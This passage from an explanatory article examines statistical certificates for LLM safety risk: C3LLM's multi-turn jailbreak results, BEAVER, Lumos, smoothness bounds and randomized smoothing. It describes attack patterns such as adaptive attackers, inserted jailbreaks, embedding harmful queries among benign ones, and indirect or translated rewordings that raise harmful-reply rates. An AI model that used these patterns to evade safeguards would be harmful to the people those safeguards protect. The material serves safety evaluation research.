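| Graph path, harmful ending | 0.229–0.508 | 0.432–0.718 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.045–0.243 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.013–0.165 |
| Adaptive with rejection | 0.212–0.488 | 0.452–0.735 | 0.146–0.403 | 0.101–0.337 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.005–0.137 |
| **Cybercrime** | | | | | | |
| Random node with jailbreaks | 0.721–0.935 | 0.652–0.892 | 0.374–0.663 | 0.086–0.314 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.000–0.071 |
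| Graph path | 0.472–0.753 | 0.403–0.691 | 0.264–0.548 | 0.229–0.508 | 0.123–0.371 | 0.001–0.106 |
| Graph path, harmful ending | 0.543–0.813 | 0.533–0.805 | 0.432–0.718 | 0.309–0.597 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.001–0.106 |
| Adaptive with rejection | 0.543–0.813 | 0.565–0.830 | 0.393–0.682 | 0.318–0.607 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.000–0.071 |

The choice of distribution can double a model's measured risk. For DeepSeek-R1 on chemical and biological scenarios, one distribution gave an interval of 0.554 to 0.821, which corresponds to 35 failures in 50 conversations. Another gave an interval of 0.221 to 0.498, which corresponds to 17 or 18 failures. The judge and the 100 queries per scenario were the same in both cases.

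However, the random node distribution ignores the links and is also the only one with jailbreaks. With a 20% chance of a jailbreak at each query, about 67% of its five-query conversations contain at least one. When Wang and colleagues varied this probability in a separate test on a single scenario, higher values generally raised the bounds for DeepSeek-R1, Mistral-Large and Llama, but made little difference for Claude and gpt-oss. The jailbreaks are therefore a likely reason for DeepSeek's high figure.

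The better-defended models show the reverse pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 had its lowest cybercrime risk under the random node distribution and its highest under the adaptive distribution and the path with a harmful ending, where the interval corresponds to 16 failures in 50. The results don't follow the ranking that Wang and colleagues give on Amazon's research website, which describes the four distributions as rising levels of attacker skill, from random nodes to adaptive steering. DeepSeek-R1 failed most often under random nodes, and for most models the adaptive attacker did about as well as a path with a harmful ending.

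Comparisons between models also depend on the distribution. On cybercrime, Llama appears far riskier than gpt-oss under random nodes (0.374–0.663 against 0.086–0.314), but the two appear about equally risky on the plain graph path (0.264–0.548 against 0.229–0.508). Some differences are large enough to persist under all four distributions. For example, Claude's interval on chemical and biological scenarios is always entirely below Mistral's.

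Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest cybercrime figures. Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's low risk largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content, so its intervals apply to the model with those guardrails and may not hold without them.

The February 2026 revision of the paper added a third category, illegal activity, with 30 scenarios for Claude, gpt-oss and Llama but only ten for Mistral and DeepSeek. Under the adaptive distribution, the median interval for gpt-oss was 0.005 to 0.137 for illegal activity and 0.318 to 0.607 for cybercrime. A certificate for one topic is therefore a poor guide to another, even with the same method and model.

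Wang and colleagues also read individual conversations to see why models failed. Some models refused a harmful query when it came alone but answered it when it came among other questions, even loosely related ones. In other cases, a model answered an isolated query vaguely but gave a harmful answer after earlier turns had made the user's goal clear. These are case studies, so they show that both patterns occur but not how often.

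### The comparison with fixed test sets

To find out whether ordinary tests miss risk, Wang and colleagues compared their intervals with two fixed tests built from the same queries. One test sent each of the 100 queries on its own. The other used the 20 original sequences, each with five queries about one person or book. They counted the specifications in which C3LLM's lower limit exceeded the fixed test's failure rate by more than 0.05.

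In the comparison with single queries, this happened in 982 of 1,360 specifications (72%) across five models. Wang and colleagues conclude that single-query tests substantially underestimate risk. But the fixed test gives a rate per query, whereas C3LLM gives a rate per conversation of five replies. If each reply carried a 10% risk regardless of the earlier turns, the risk per conversation would already be 41%.

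The test with 20 original sequences avoids this problem, and the gap is much smaller. C3LLM's lower limit was clearly higher than the fixed test's rate in 170 of the 1,360 specifications (12.5%), including 68 for Mistral and three for gpt-oss. With 272 intervals per model, up to seven lower limits could lie above the true risk by chance, so the three for gpt-oss are weak evidence of a gap. The count also leaves out specifications in which the fixed test gave the higher rate.

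Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are not directly comparable. Even where C3LLM gives a higher figure, the fixed sequences underestimate risk only if the graph's distribution better matches the conversations the model will have. The 20 fixed sequences follow one subject from start to finish, which may be closer to how some people talk.

### How much the settings matter

The results could depend on the method's many settings, so Wang and colleagues varied each setting on one randomly chosen scenario.

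Longer conversations generally raised the risk. In tests with one, three, five, seven and nine queries, the bounds rose with length for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. They changed little for gpt-oss, and little for Mistral, which already failed often in short conversations. A certificate for five-query conversations therefore doesn't cover longer ones.

Other settings mattered less. Graphs with 50 to 150 queries gave similar bounds. So did different weights in the adaptive process, though the bounds tended to peak when the favoured neighbours had two to three times the weight of the others. For Llama, the only model in this test, varying the lower similarity limit between 0.2 and 0.5 or the upper one between 0.7 and 1.0 had no significant effect. This was tested on only one scenario, so it may not hold for the other 67.

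Wang and colleagues chose 50 sequences to balance sampling effort against precision, because the intervals seemed to settle at about that number. However, the intervals keep narrowing as more conversations are sampled. If half of the conversations fail, the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81 with ten conversations, from 0.36 to 0.64 with 50 and from 0.40 to 0.60 with 100. Wang and colleagues also repeated one specification ten times and found that the bounds varied little. This test measures only the variation from drawing new sequences from the same graph, not the variation from building a new graph.

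Fifty conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 often fails, but too few to show that a model is safe. Claude's interval of 0.001 to 0.106, which corresponds to one failure in 50, includes risks of both one in 1,000 and one in ten. A developer would need to distinguish between those two risks for harms that Wang and colleagues call catastrophic.

### What the certificate covers

Each interval applies to one constructed distribution, with GPT-4o as the judge. If a developer certifies a model on the graph for one target and finds a risk between 0.22 and 0.50, that interval doesn't bound the risk for users who ask about something else, or who ask about the same thing in words that aren't among the 100 queries. In three of the four distributions, the next query doesn't depend on the model's replies, and in the adaptive one it depends only on whether the model refused.

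The 50 sequences are independent draws from their graph, even though they share queries. But they form a single cluster when generalising to other queries about the same target. If the three query-writing models had produced a different 100 queries, all 50 sequences would have changed together, and the interval doesn't allow for this. Two of the writers, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large, were also among the tested models and had the highest risks. The intervals don't show whether models fail more often on queries they wrote themselves.

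Embedding similarity determines which sequences the process can draw and how often, but it plays no part in the statistical proof. Once the distribution is fixed, Clopper-Pearson requires only independent draws and a yes-or-no judgement on each. If the queries had been linked by coin toss, the intervals would have been equally valid, but for a less natural set of conversations. Wang and colleagues defend the similarity links as an approximation of how a user might move from one question to a related one. They may be right, but the 95% confidence level doesn't account for the possibility that they are wrong. C3LLM also doesn't rely on a safe reply to one query being evidence about similar queries.

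#### From a probability to a share of sequences

Wang and colleagues interpret a lower limit of 0.4 as at least 40% of all possible sequences, which is valid only if every sequence is equally likely. Sequences of random nodes without jailbreaks would meet this condition, but paths through the graph don't, even though each choice along a path is uniform.

A graph might split into two separate groups of 50 queries, with ten neighbours per query in group A and 40 in group B. Without the rule against repeats, group A would contain 50 × 10⁴ = 500,000 paths of five queries, and group B would contain 50 × 40⁴ = 128 million. The process picks its last query from all 100 with equal probability, so half of its conversations come from each group. If every path in A fails and no path in B does, the risk is 50%, but only 0.4% of the paths fail. The two figures differ because a given path through a sparse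 part of the graph is much more likely than one through a dense part.

#### Medians of intervals

For each category, the table gives the median of 28 lower limits and the median of 28 upper limits. Each underlying interval is for the risk of one specification, so the two medians don't form a 95% interval, or one with any known confidence level, for the category.

A median can also hide the worst scenarios. Suppose a model fails in 1 of 50 conversations in each of 15 scenarios and in 40 of 50 in each of the other 13. The median interval would be 0.001 to 0.106, even though the model failed in 38% of all conversations. So Claude's low median on chemical and biological scenarios shows that its risk was low in at least about half of them. Readers need the results for each scenario to learn about the rest.

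The same data would support a proper and much narrower interval for the average risk over the 28 scenarios. With 50 conversations per scenario, the sample has 1,400 conversations, and the usual approximation gives a margin of error of at most 2.6 percentage points. The average would still describe only these 28 scenarios, because nobody drew them at random from all the ways of asking for help with a weapon.

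The study's best-known figure, a certified lower bound of over 70% for DeepSeek-R1, is also a median. It is the highest median lower bound in the table, across all models, distributions and categories. About half of DeepSeek-R1's cybercrime scenarios had a lower bound above it, and about half had one below.

#### Comparing models that face different conversations

Under the adaptive distribution, each refusal by the model makes a milder next query more likely, so a model that refuses often may face an easier conversation than one that answers everything. Claude refused about 15% of queries and gpt-oss about 20%. Each model's interval is valid for its own distribution, but intervals for different models apply to different sets of conversations.

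This design is reasonable because the attacker's strategy is the same for every model, and a real attacker would also change course after a refusal. The intervals therefore compare how models fare against one strategy. They can't show which model would fail more often if both received the same messages. The graph paths are better for that comparison because the model has no influence on them.

Wang and colleagues also criticise existing benchmarks for providing no confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risk. C3LLM doesn't provide these either, because its intervals bound an average over a distribution.

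### Writing the distribution as a program

C3LLM's guarantee depends on a script that draws sequences exactly as the formulas prescribe, and mistakes are easy to make. For instance, when a walk reaches a dead end, a correct script can discard the whole sequence and start again. A script that only goes back one step and tries another neighbour would draw from a different distribution, but its interval would still look normal.

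Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) address this in *Lumos* with a programming language for certifying language models. They argue that developers using ordinary scripts have to make sure by hand that the statistics are sound. Such scripts also mix the definition of the test with technical details, so safety researchers and policy makers who aren't engineers can't check what the test covers.

In Lumos, a developer describes the space of tests as a graph. The points can be questions in a conversation or facts about the world, and the links show which of them belong together. The developer writes a rule for drawing part of the graph at random. The rule can use relative weights, such as "twice as likely", which Lumos converts into probabilities. A template turns each drawn part into a prompt, a check marks the model's response as acceptable or not, and a built-in routine computes the Clopper-Pearson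 interval. Lumos is designed to draw the prompts independently from the same distribution, as that interval requires.

Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote C3LLM's graph-path specification as a short Lumos program. The program represents a conversation as a path of different questions in which each consecutive pair is linked. Another team can replace the question graph or change how the path is sampled without changing the rest of the program. Chaudhary and colleagues also report that leading language models can write correct Lumos programs without having seen examples.

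The language makes it easier for auditors to see what a certificate covers. An auditor could read the program and notice that every conversation has exactly five queries, or that an unusual topic makes up half of the sample. But a program can describe an unrealistic distribution as precisely as a realistic one, so the auditor still needs data about users to judge whether the distribution resembles what users do.

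### Bounding each prompt before sampling prompts

Because C3LLM runs one conversation per sequence, a risk of 40% could mean that every sequence fails 40% of the time, or that 40% of the sequences always fail. *BEAVER*, from the same university group as C3LLM and Lumos, presents a way to tell these cases apart for single prompts.

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER uses these probabilities directly instead of sampling replies. It builds a tree of possible replies and always extends the most likely unfinished one. When a reply is complete, BEAVER uses a fixed rule to mark it as acceptable or harmful and adds its probability to the total for that label.

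Suppose that partway through the computation, the acceptable replies have a total probability of 0.55, the harmful ones 0.15, and the unfinished ones 0.30. The single-query risk is then between 0.15 and 0.45, with the upper limit reached if every unfinished reply turns out to be harmful. These limits are certain, given the rule and the model's probabilities, so they need no confidence level. More computation can only bring them closer together.

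*BEAVER* classes a prompt as risky if its single-query risk is certain to be above 10%, and as safe if it is certain to be 10% or less. If the lower and upper limits on the risk lie on either side of 10%, the prompt is left unclassified. The method found many more risky prompts than a comparison method that samples replies and adds up their probabilities. On a toxic-language test with 300 prompts, it classed 281 as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while the sampling method classed 52 as risky.

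The researchers again used statistics to go from single prompts to a distribution. For each of three tasks, they paired each ordinary test request with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts and gave every pair equal probability. They drew 300 pairs, applied BEAVER to each, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of pairs that BEAVER classes as risky.

On a task about leaked email addresses, this share was at least 42% for each of five models, with 95% confidence. On insecure code, it was at least 27% for every model. The lower limits varied more on toxic language, where they were between 83% and 90% for three of the models, but 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

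These percentages are shares of prompts, so they aren't directly comparable to C3LLM's failure rates, but they do imply a lower bound on the failure rate. If at least 42% of prompts each have more than a 10% chance of a harmful reply, the risk over the whole distribution is above 4.2%. The true risk may be much higher, because a prompt that fails 11% of the time counts the same as one that always fails.

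The lower limits are also more useful than the upper ones, because open prompts count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxic language, BEAVER classed 54 of the 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 open. The interval for the share classed as risky runs from about 14% to 23%. But an upper limit on the true share has to count every open prompt as risky, which makes the share in the sample 53% and the upper limit about 58%.

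BEAVER needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on models they reach only through a company's interface. Its guarantees apply to replies sampled at temperature 1, where the model uses its token probabilities unchanged. The experiments limited replies to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, because the number of possible replies grows quickly with length. A conversation with five full replies would contain far more tokens, so testers still have to sample replies and accept a statistical bound.

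## Does a safe answer in one conversation tell us about similar conversations?

The bounds so far depend on the number of failures in a sample, not on what the conversations are about. Developers often reason from content too. If a model refuses a request, they expect it to refuse another that means nearly the same thing. If this held with known precision, a finite set of tests could bound the risk of every conversation, including those an attacker would pick, without knowledge of Q or P.

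### The smoothness assumption and its cost

Let r(x) be the probability of a failure when a user sends the messages of conversation x and the model's replies vary at random. For one query, this is the single-query risk. Let d(x, y) be a distance between two conversations, such as the distance between their embedding vectors. The assumption is that, for every pair of conversations,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

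where L is a known number. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous. If every conversation lies within distance e of a tested one, then each untested conversation x has a tested neighbour y with

r(x) ≤ r(y) + L × e.

With L = 1 and e = 0.05, an untested conversation's risk could be at most five percentage points above its neighbour's risk, r(y). The developer also needs to know r(y), and lowering its 95% upper bound to 1% takes 299 replies to the same messages, all of them safe.

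The larger difficulty is placing a test near every conversation. Suppose conversations differ along 20 independent directions, each running from 0 to 1. Ten steps along each direction would require 10²⁰ tests, which would take about three million years at a million tests per second. Even then, some conversations would lie 0.22 from the nearest test, so the margin would be 22 percentage points if L = 1. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 10⁴⁷ tests. A random sample doesn't need this many tests because it bounds only an average.

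Embedding vectors usually have hundreds of coordinates, but real conversations may vary along far fewer directions. If there were five, testing every combination of ten steps along each would take 100,000 tests, which a developer could run. Whether ten steps are enough depends on L.

### Rewriting the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how much the risk from a single query changes with its wording. They used the language model Grok-3 to produce 25 ordinary rewrites of each harmful query, none meant to trick the tested model. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four queries about biosecurity, which left 309 queries. They estimated the risk of each rewrite by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the tested model and reweighting the results.

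Rewording a query often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand for the riskiest rewrite, about 300 million times as high. For another query, the risk rose from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

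A risk of 5 in a trillion is too small to confirm by direct sampling, and picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the difference. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 replies directly for each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the queries with the original wording and to 61% with the rewrite that had the highest estimated risk. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

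The rewrites generally keep the meaning of the original, but some drop part of a request or replace a word with a harsher one. These differences could account for some of the change in risk, though users rephrasing the same request in their own words would introduce similar ones.

### From jumps in risk to an empty bound

If two conversations at distance d differ in risk by J, then L must be at least J/d. Suppose each rewrite lies at distance 0.1 from its original. The jump from 0.02% to 45% then requires L to be at least about 4.5. If tests are spaced so that e = 0.1, the bound on an untested conversation would be about 45 percentage points above its neighbour's risk.

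Spacing the tests more closely would take an impractical number of them. With L = 4.5, a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires every conversation to lie within 0.00022 of a tested conversation. Even if conversations varied along only five directions, this would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ tests.

The jump from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand requires L to be only 0.015, because the risk rises by just 0.15 percentage points. Over a distance of 0.1, that L still allows the risk to rise by 1,500 times a one-in-a-million target. We could instead limit the factor by which risk may change over a given distance. To allow for the same jump, that factor would have to be at least 300 million over a distance of 0.1. If a tested conversation had a risk of one in a million, the upper bound for an untested neighbour would then be 300, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

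These calculations may also underestimate L, because observed jumps give only a lower bound on it. A certificate requires an upper bound that holds across all pairs, including untested ones. Mathematicians can try to derive one from the network itself, but *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that standard self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens in today's language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

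Developers can train a network to have a finite constant, but this makes it less capable. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and Cesista, 2025) describes doing this for a language model with 145 million parameters. With a constant below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, the provable bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. A proof that starts from 10²⁶⁴ won't produce a useful L, though the true sensitivity may be far lower. The constant also describes the network's numerical output rather than its risk.

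Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem when they composed safety bounds over several turns in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They derived one condition of their method from Lipschitz constants, but noted that in many practical settings this derivation guarantees only that the safety probability is at least zero. In their experiments, they estimated that probability by sampling instead.

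### What embedding similarity leaves out

Even with a reliable L, embedding distance might be the wrong measure of similarity. Embedding models tend to place texts on the same subject close together, but whether a model should refuse depends on what the user wants done. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, while the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. The paper also includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry and "liquidate assets" in venture capital.

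A model that correctly answers a harmless prompt may or may not refuse a similar harmful one. Most conversations in a sample of ordinary use are harmless, so the sample could contain hundreds of safe conversations about chemistry without testing how the model handles a request for help with a weapon.

Refusal can also vary between requests that are equally harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal activity. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, and that this pattern recurs in five model families. A model can therefore internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this gap.

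Wording can also change a model's internal harmfulness signal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were blunt and 340 of them when they were indirect. The signal fell as the wording softened.

Models are also inconsistent about harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 prompts from 2,000 harmless requests and their paraphrases. They scored how differently a model processed each prompt it refused and the five most similar prompts it accepted. Although Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above the paper's threshold for a severe contradiction, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Paraphrases needed an embedding similarity of only 0.60 to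 be included, so some of the accepted prompts may not be very similar to the refused ones.

The format of a conversation can matter even if the user's words stay the same. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests in ordinary chat with requests to models that could call tools, such as software functions. The threshold for refusal was different with tools, and much of the change appeared as soon as the tools were available, before anyone told the model to use one. If d compares only the users' messages, two conversations with the same messages are at distance zero even if only one includes tools. The smoothness assumption then requires them to have the same risk, however large L is.

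A measured jump in risk may come from the judge rather than the tested model. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that scores the safety of text, on differently worded refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was above 0.95 for every wording, but for some prompts, replacing one refusal with another changed the score by more than 0.9.

### Averages over many wordings

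A developer can still estimate an average, and averages vary much less than the risks of single wordings. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent all the forms to five models from 2024 and 2025, at temperature 0. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful reply.

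| Model | Original wording | Average of the five forms | At least one of the five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

For every model, the original wording gave a rate within five percentage points of the average. No form was the most dangerous for all models, and most of the statistically clear differences were reductions in harm. Yet 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in another.

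To check whether chance explained these new failures, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times. No response changed from safe to harmful. Repeating a test at temperature 0 therefore doesn't show whether another wording would fail. Changes in meaning don't explain the failures either. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests with at least one failure fell from 27.8% to 25.9% when they counted only rewrites that a judge model rated as keeping the intent.

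GPT-4o-mini failed on 28 requests in English and 50 in Chinese. Of the 342 requests it answered safely in English, it failed on 24 in Chinese, or 7.0%, compared with 13.5% of all requests. A request answered safely in English was therefore about half as likely as the average request to get a harmful answer in Chinese. A harmful answer in English was much more informative, since the model also failed in Chinese on 26 of those 28 requests.

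*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found a similar difference between average refusal rates and results for individual requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that the model didn't refuse. These figures are compatible because, if each wording had an independent 5% chance of failure, eight wordings per prompt would produce at least one failure for about a third of prompts.

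Testers can use the stability of averages by including the wording in Q. For each test conversation, they draw a request and then one of its wordings at random. A Clopper-Pearson bound on the results covers the average risk over requests and wordings, and it requires no extra tests and no assumption about smoothness. C3LLM's intervals don't require that assumption either.

The testers still have to decide how likely each wording is. Zhou and colleagues caution that their five forms aren't a sample from any defined population of wordings, so their averages describe only those forms. The average can also be low when one wording is dangerous. If one of 26 wordings fails 19% of the time and the others never fail, the average risk is 0.7%, but an attacker could use the bad wording every time.

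### Making a system smooth by adding noise

Developers can also use randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition, to build a system whose output is smooth whatever the underlying model does. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. Two nearly identical images produce nearly the same mix of noisy copies, so the most common answer can't change abruptly.

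With two possible answers, let p be the share of noisy copies that get the more common one, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer is then the same for every image within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this distance is 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier. It also implies that the share of copies with a given answer changes by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance, so the developer sets L by choosing σ. More noise gives a smaller L but destroys more of the image.

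*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that normally distributed noise doesn't work on tokens because a token can't change by a small fraction. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead studies methods that randomly hide or replace tokens. The simplest version hides each token of a prompt independently with probability β. A detector scores each partly hidden copy from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Let g(x) be the average score over all possible copies of prompt x.

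Suppose an attacker changes d tokens of x to produce x′. With probability βᵈ, the system hides all d of those positions, and the copies of x and x′ are then identical. The scores can differ only in the remaining cases, which gives

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

The table gives the largest possible fall in the average score, 1 − βᵈ.

| Share of tokens hidden (β) | One token changed | Two tokens changed | Five tokens changed |
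|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The fall is modest only in the last row, and a detector that can read just one token in ten will often miss the request in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues computed certificates for 50 harmful prompts, using a million noisy copies of each. With β = 10% and GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates guaranteed, at 99% confidence for each prompt, that the smoothed system would still flag the prompt after changes to about two tokens on average. The averages for three smaller open models were between one and two tokens.

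Even these results depend on a very sensitive detector, which flags a prompt if its average score exceeds 0.000046. With β = 10%, changing one token can reduce a perfect score of 1 to 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.1 or higher, the certificate couldn't cover even one changed token. Chen and colleagues found that the average radius fell to zero at such thresholds in the settings they checked.

The certified neighbourhoods can't grow much without covering prompts that are no longer harmful. If a request is harmful because of two words, one for an action and one for its target, replacing both can make it harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could change in each prompt without being able to remove the harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12. They conclude that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning differs. A paraphrase,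 for example, can change most of the tokens and keep the meaning.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, applies the idea to whole replies. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's replies are jailbroken. If each copy independently has a probability α of a safe outcome, the probability that the defence holds, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states it, is

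Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With N = 10 and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. However, the proof calculates α by assuming that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, that an attack with k or more changed characters may still succeed with a small probability. Both assumptions suit attacks that rely on a fragile string of characters. A harmful request in plain words usually remains readable after a few typing errors, so the vote offers little protection against it.

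The multi-turn certificates of Liu and colleagues also cover only small edits. Their main setting allows five changed characters per message, and most of the rewrites that Angell and colleagues tested exceed that limit because they replace several words.

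## What if real conversations come from a different distribution than the tested ones?

Suppose that a model fails in every conversation held in Welsh and in no others. If one in 10,000 conversations under Q is in Welsh, a test of 520 conversations has a 95% chance of finding no failures. The developer then reports that R(Q) is below 0.57%, which is true, because R(Q) is 0.01%. But if a council in Wales adopts the model and half of the conversations there are in Welsh, R(P) is 50%.

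This is a milder version of Kaur's extreme case, in which R(Q) is close to zero and R(P) is close to 1. A clean test therefore sets no limit on R(P) unless we assume something about how P and Q are related. A larger test doesn't remove the problem, because even if a sample of 52,000 conversations would almost certainly include some in Welsh, the failures could just as well be in a kind of conversation a thousand times rarer.

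### Assumptions that restore a bound

Several assumptions limit how far the real and tested distributions can differ, and each gives a bound on the risk that holds whichever conversations fail. All of them require the model and the judge to stay the same, so that a given conversation is equally likely to fail whoever starts it.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of conversations. The failures form one such set, so

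R(P) ≤ R(Q) + TV(P, Q).

If the total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions is at most 0.1, the bound rises from 0.57% to 10.6%. When a conversation is equally likely to come from the test or from deployment, the best possible classifier identifies its source with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 55% for a distance of 0.1. A developer can refute the assumption by training a classifier that is right 60% of the time on new conversations, because the distance must then be at least 0.2. A classifier that does no better than chance does not confirm the assumption, since a better one might still refute it.

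The density ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely a conversation x is under P than under Q. If it never exceeds B, then adding up the failing conversations gives

R(P) = Σ P(x) = Σ w(x) Q(x) ≤ B × R(Q).

With a cap of 10, the bound is 5.7%. This cap requires every conversation to be at least a tenth as likely in the test as in deployment, which gets harder to satisfy as conversations get longer. If the model is the same in both, the probabilities of its replies cancel, so the ratio for a whole conversation is the product of the ratios for the user's messages, each given what came before. With five user messages, a cap of 10 allows each message to be at most 1.58 times as likely in deployment as in the test. If each could be twice as likely, the cap B would have to be 32, and the bound would be 18%.

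The chi-squared divergence measures the spread of the density ratio rather than its maximum. It equals the average of w(x)² under Q, minus 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

R(P) ≤ √( R(Q) × (1 + χ²) ).

For a divergence of 3, this is √(0.0057 × 4), or about 15%. Some conversations can have a very high ratio under this assumption if they are rare enough under Q.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance h, where h² is 1 minus the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all x. Writing R for R(Q), their bound for an error rate is

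R(P) ≤ R + 2(1 − h²)√( h²(2 − h²) R(1 − R) ) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2R),

as long as h² is no more than 1 − √R. With h = 0.1, the running example gives 4.7%. The bound needs no Lipschitz constant or other knowledge of the model's internals, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to large image classifiers and to language models that label reviews.

The table compares the four bounds for the original test and for a test with 100 times as many conversations, assuming neither test finds a failure.

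| Assumption | Bound on R(P) after 520 conversations | Bound on R(P) after 52,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 0.1 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 5.7% | 0.058% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 3 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Hellinger distance at most 0.1 | 4.7% | 2.2% |

The last column shows how further testing changes each bound. As the risk bound for the tested distribution falls, the density-ratio bound falls in proportion to it and the chi-squared bound falls in proportion to its square root, but the total variation bound never falls below 10%. The rows can't be used to rank the assumptions, because 0.1 on one scale is a different amount of shift from 0.1 on another.

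All four numbers also depend on the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which the developer has to supply. Weber and colleagues say that one could in principle estimate this distance from unlabelled samples of both distributions, but that how to do so in realistic cases is still largely an open problem.

### Conversations that the test cannot produce

The total variation bound stays at 10% because a distance of 0.1 allows a tenth of P to be conversations that never occur under Q. The density ratio is infinite for these conversations, and sampling from Q gives no information about them.

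Let s be their share of P. In the worst case they all fail, so if the ratio is at most B for the remaining conversations,

R(P) ≤ B × R(Q) + s.

Suppose a developer tests only text, and 2% of real conversations include a photograph. With B = 10, the bound is 5.7% + 2% = 7.7%, and testing more text conversations doesn't reduce the added two percentage points. Finding s takes little work, because it only requires counting photographs in a sample of real conversations, without judging any replies. Williams and colleagues excluded every conversation with an attached file from their study of ChatGPT, so a bound for all of ChatGPT's traffic would have to add the share of conversations with files.

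It can also help to treat a small region as if the test had missed it. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the density ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Multiplying by the cap is equivalent to making the sample 21 times smaller, and would raise a bound of 0.57% to 12%. But the ratio must average 1 under Q, so the region can contain only about 1% of P. Counting all of it as failures gives a bound of about 1.6%.

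### Reweighting the tested conversations

A developer who knows the density ratio of each tested conversation can estimate R(P) directly instead of assuming the worst. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ,

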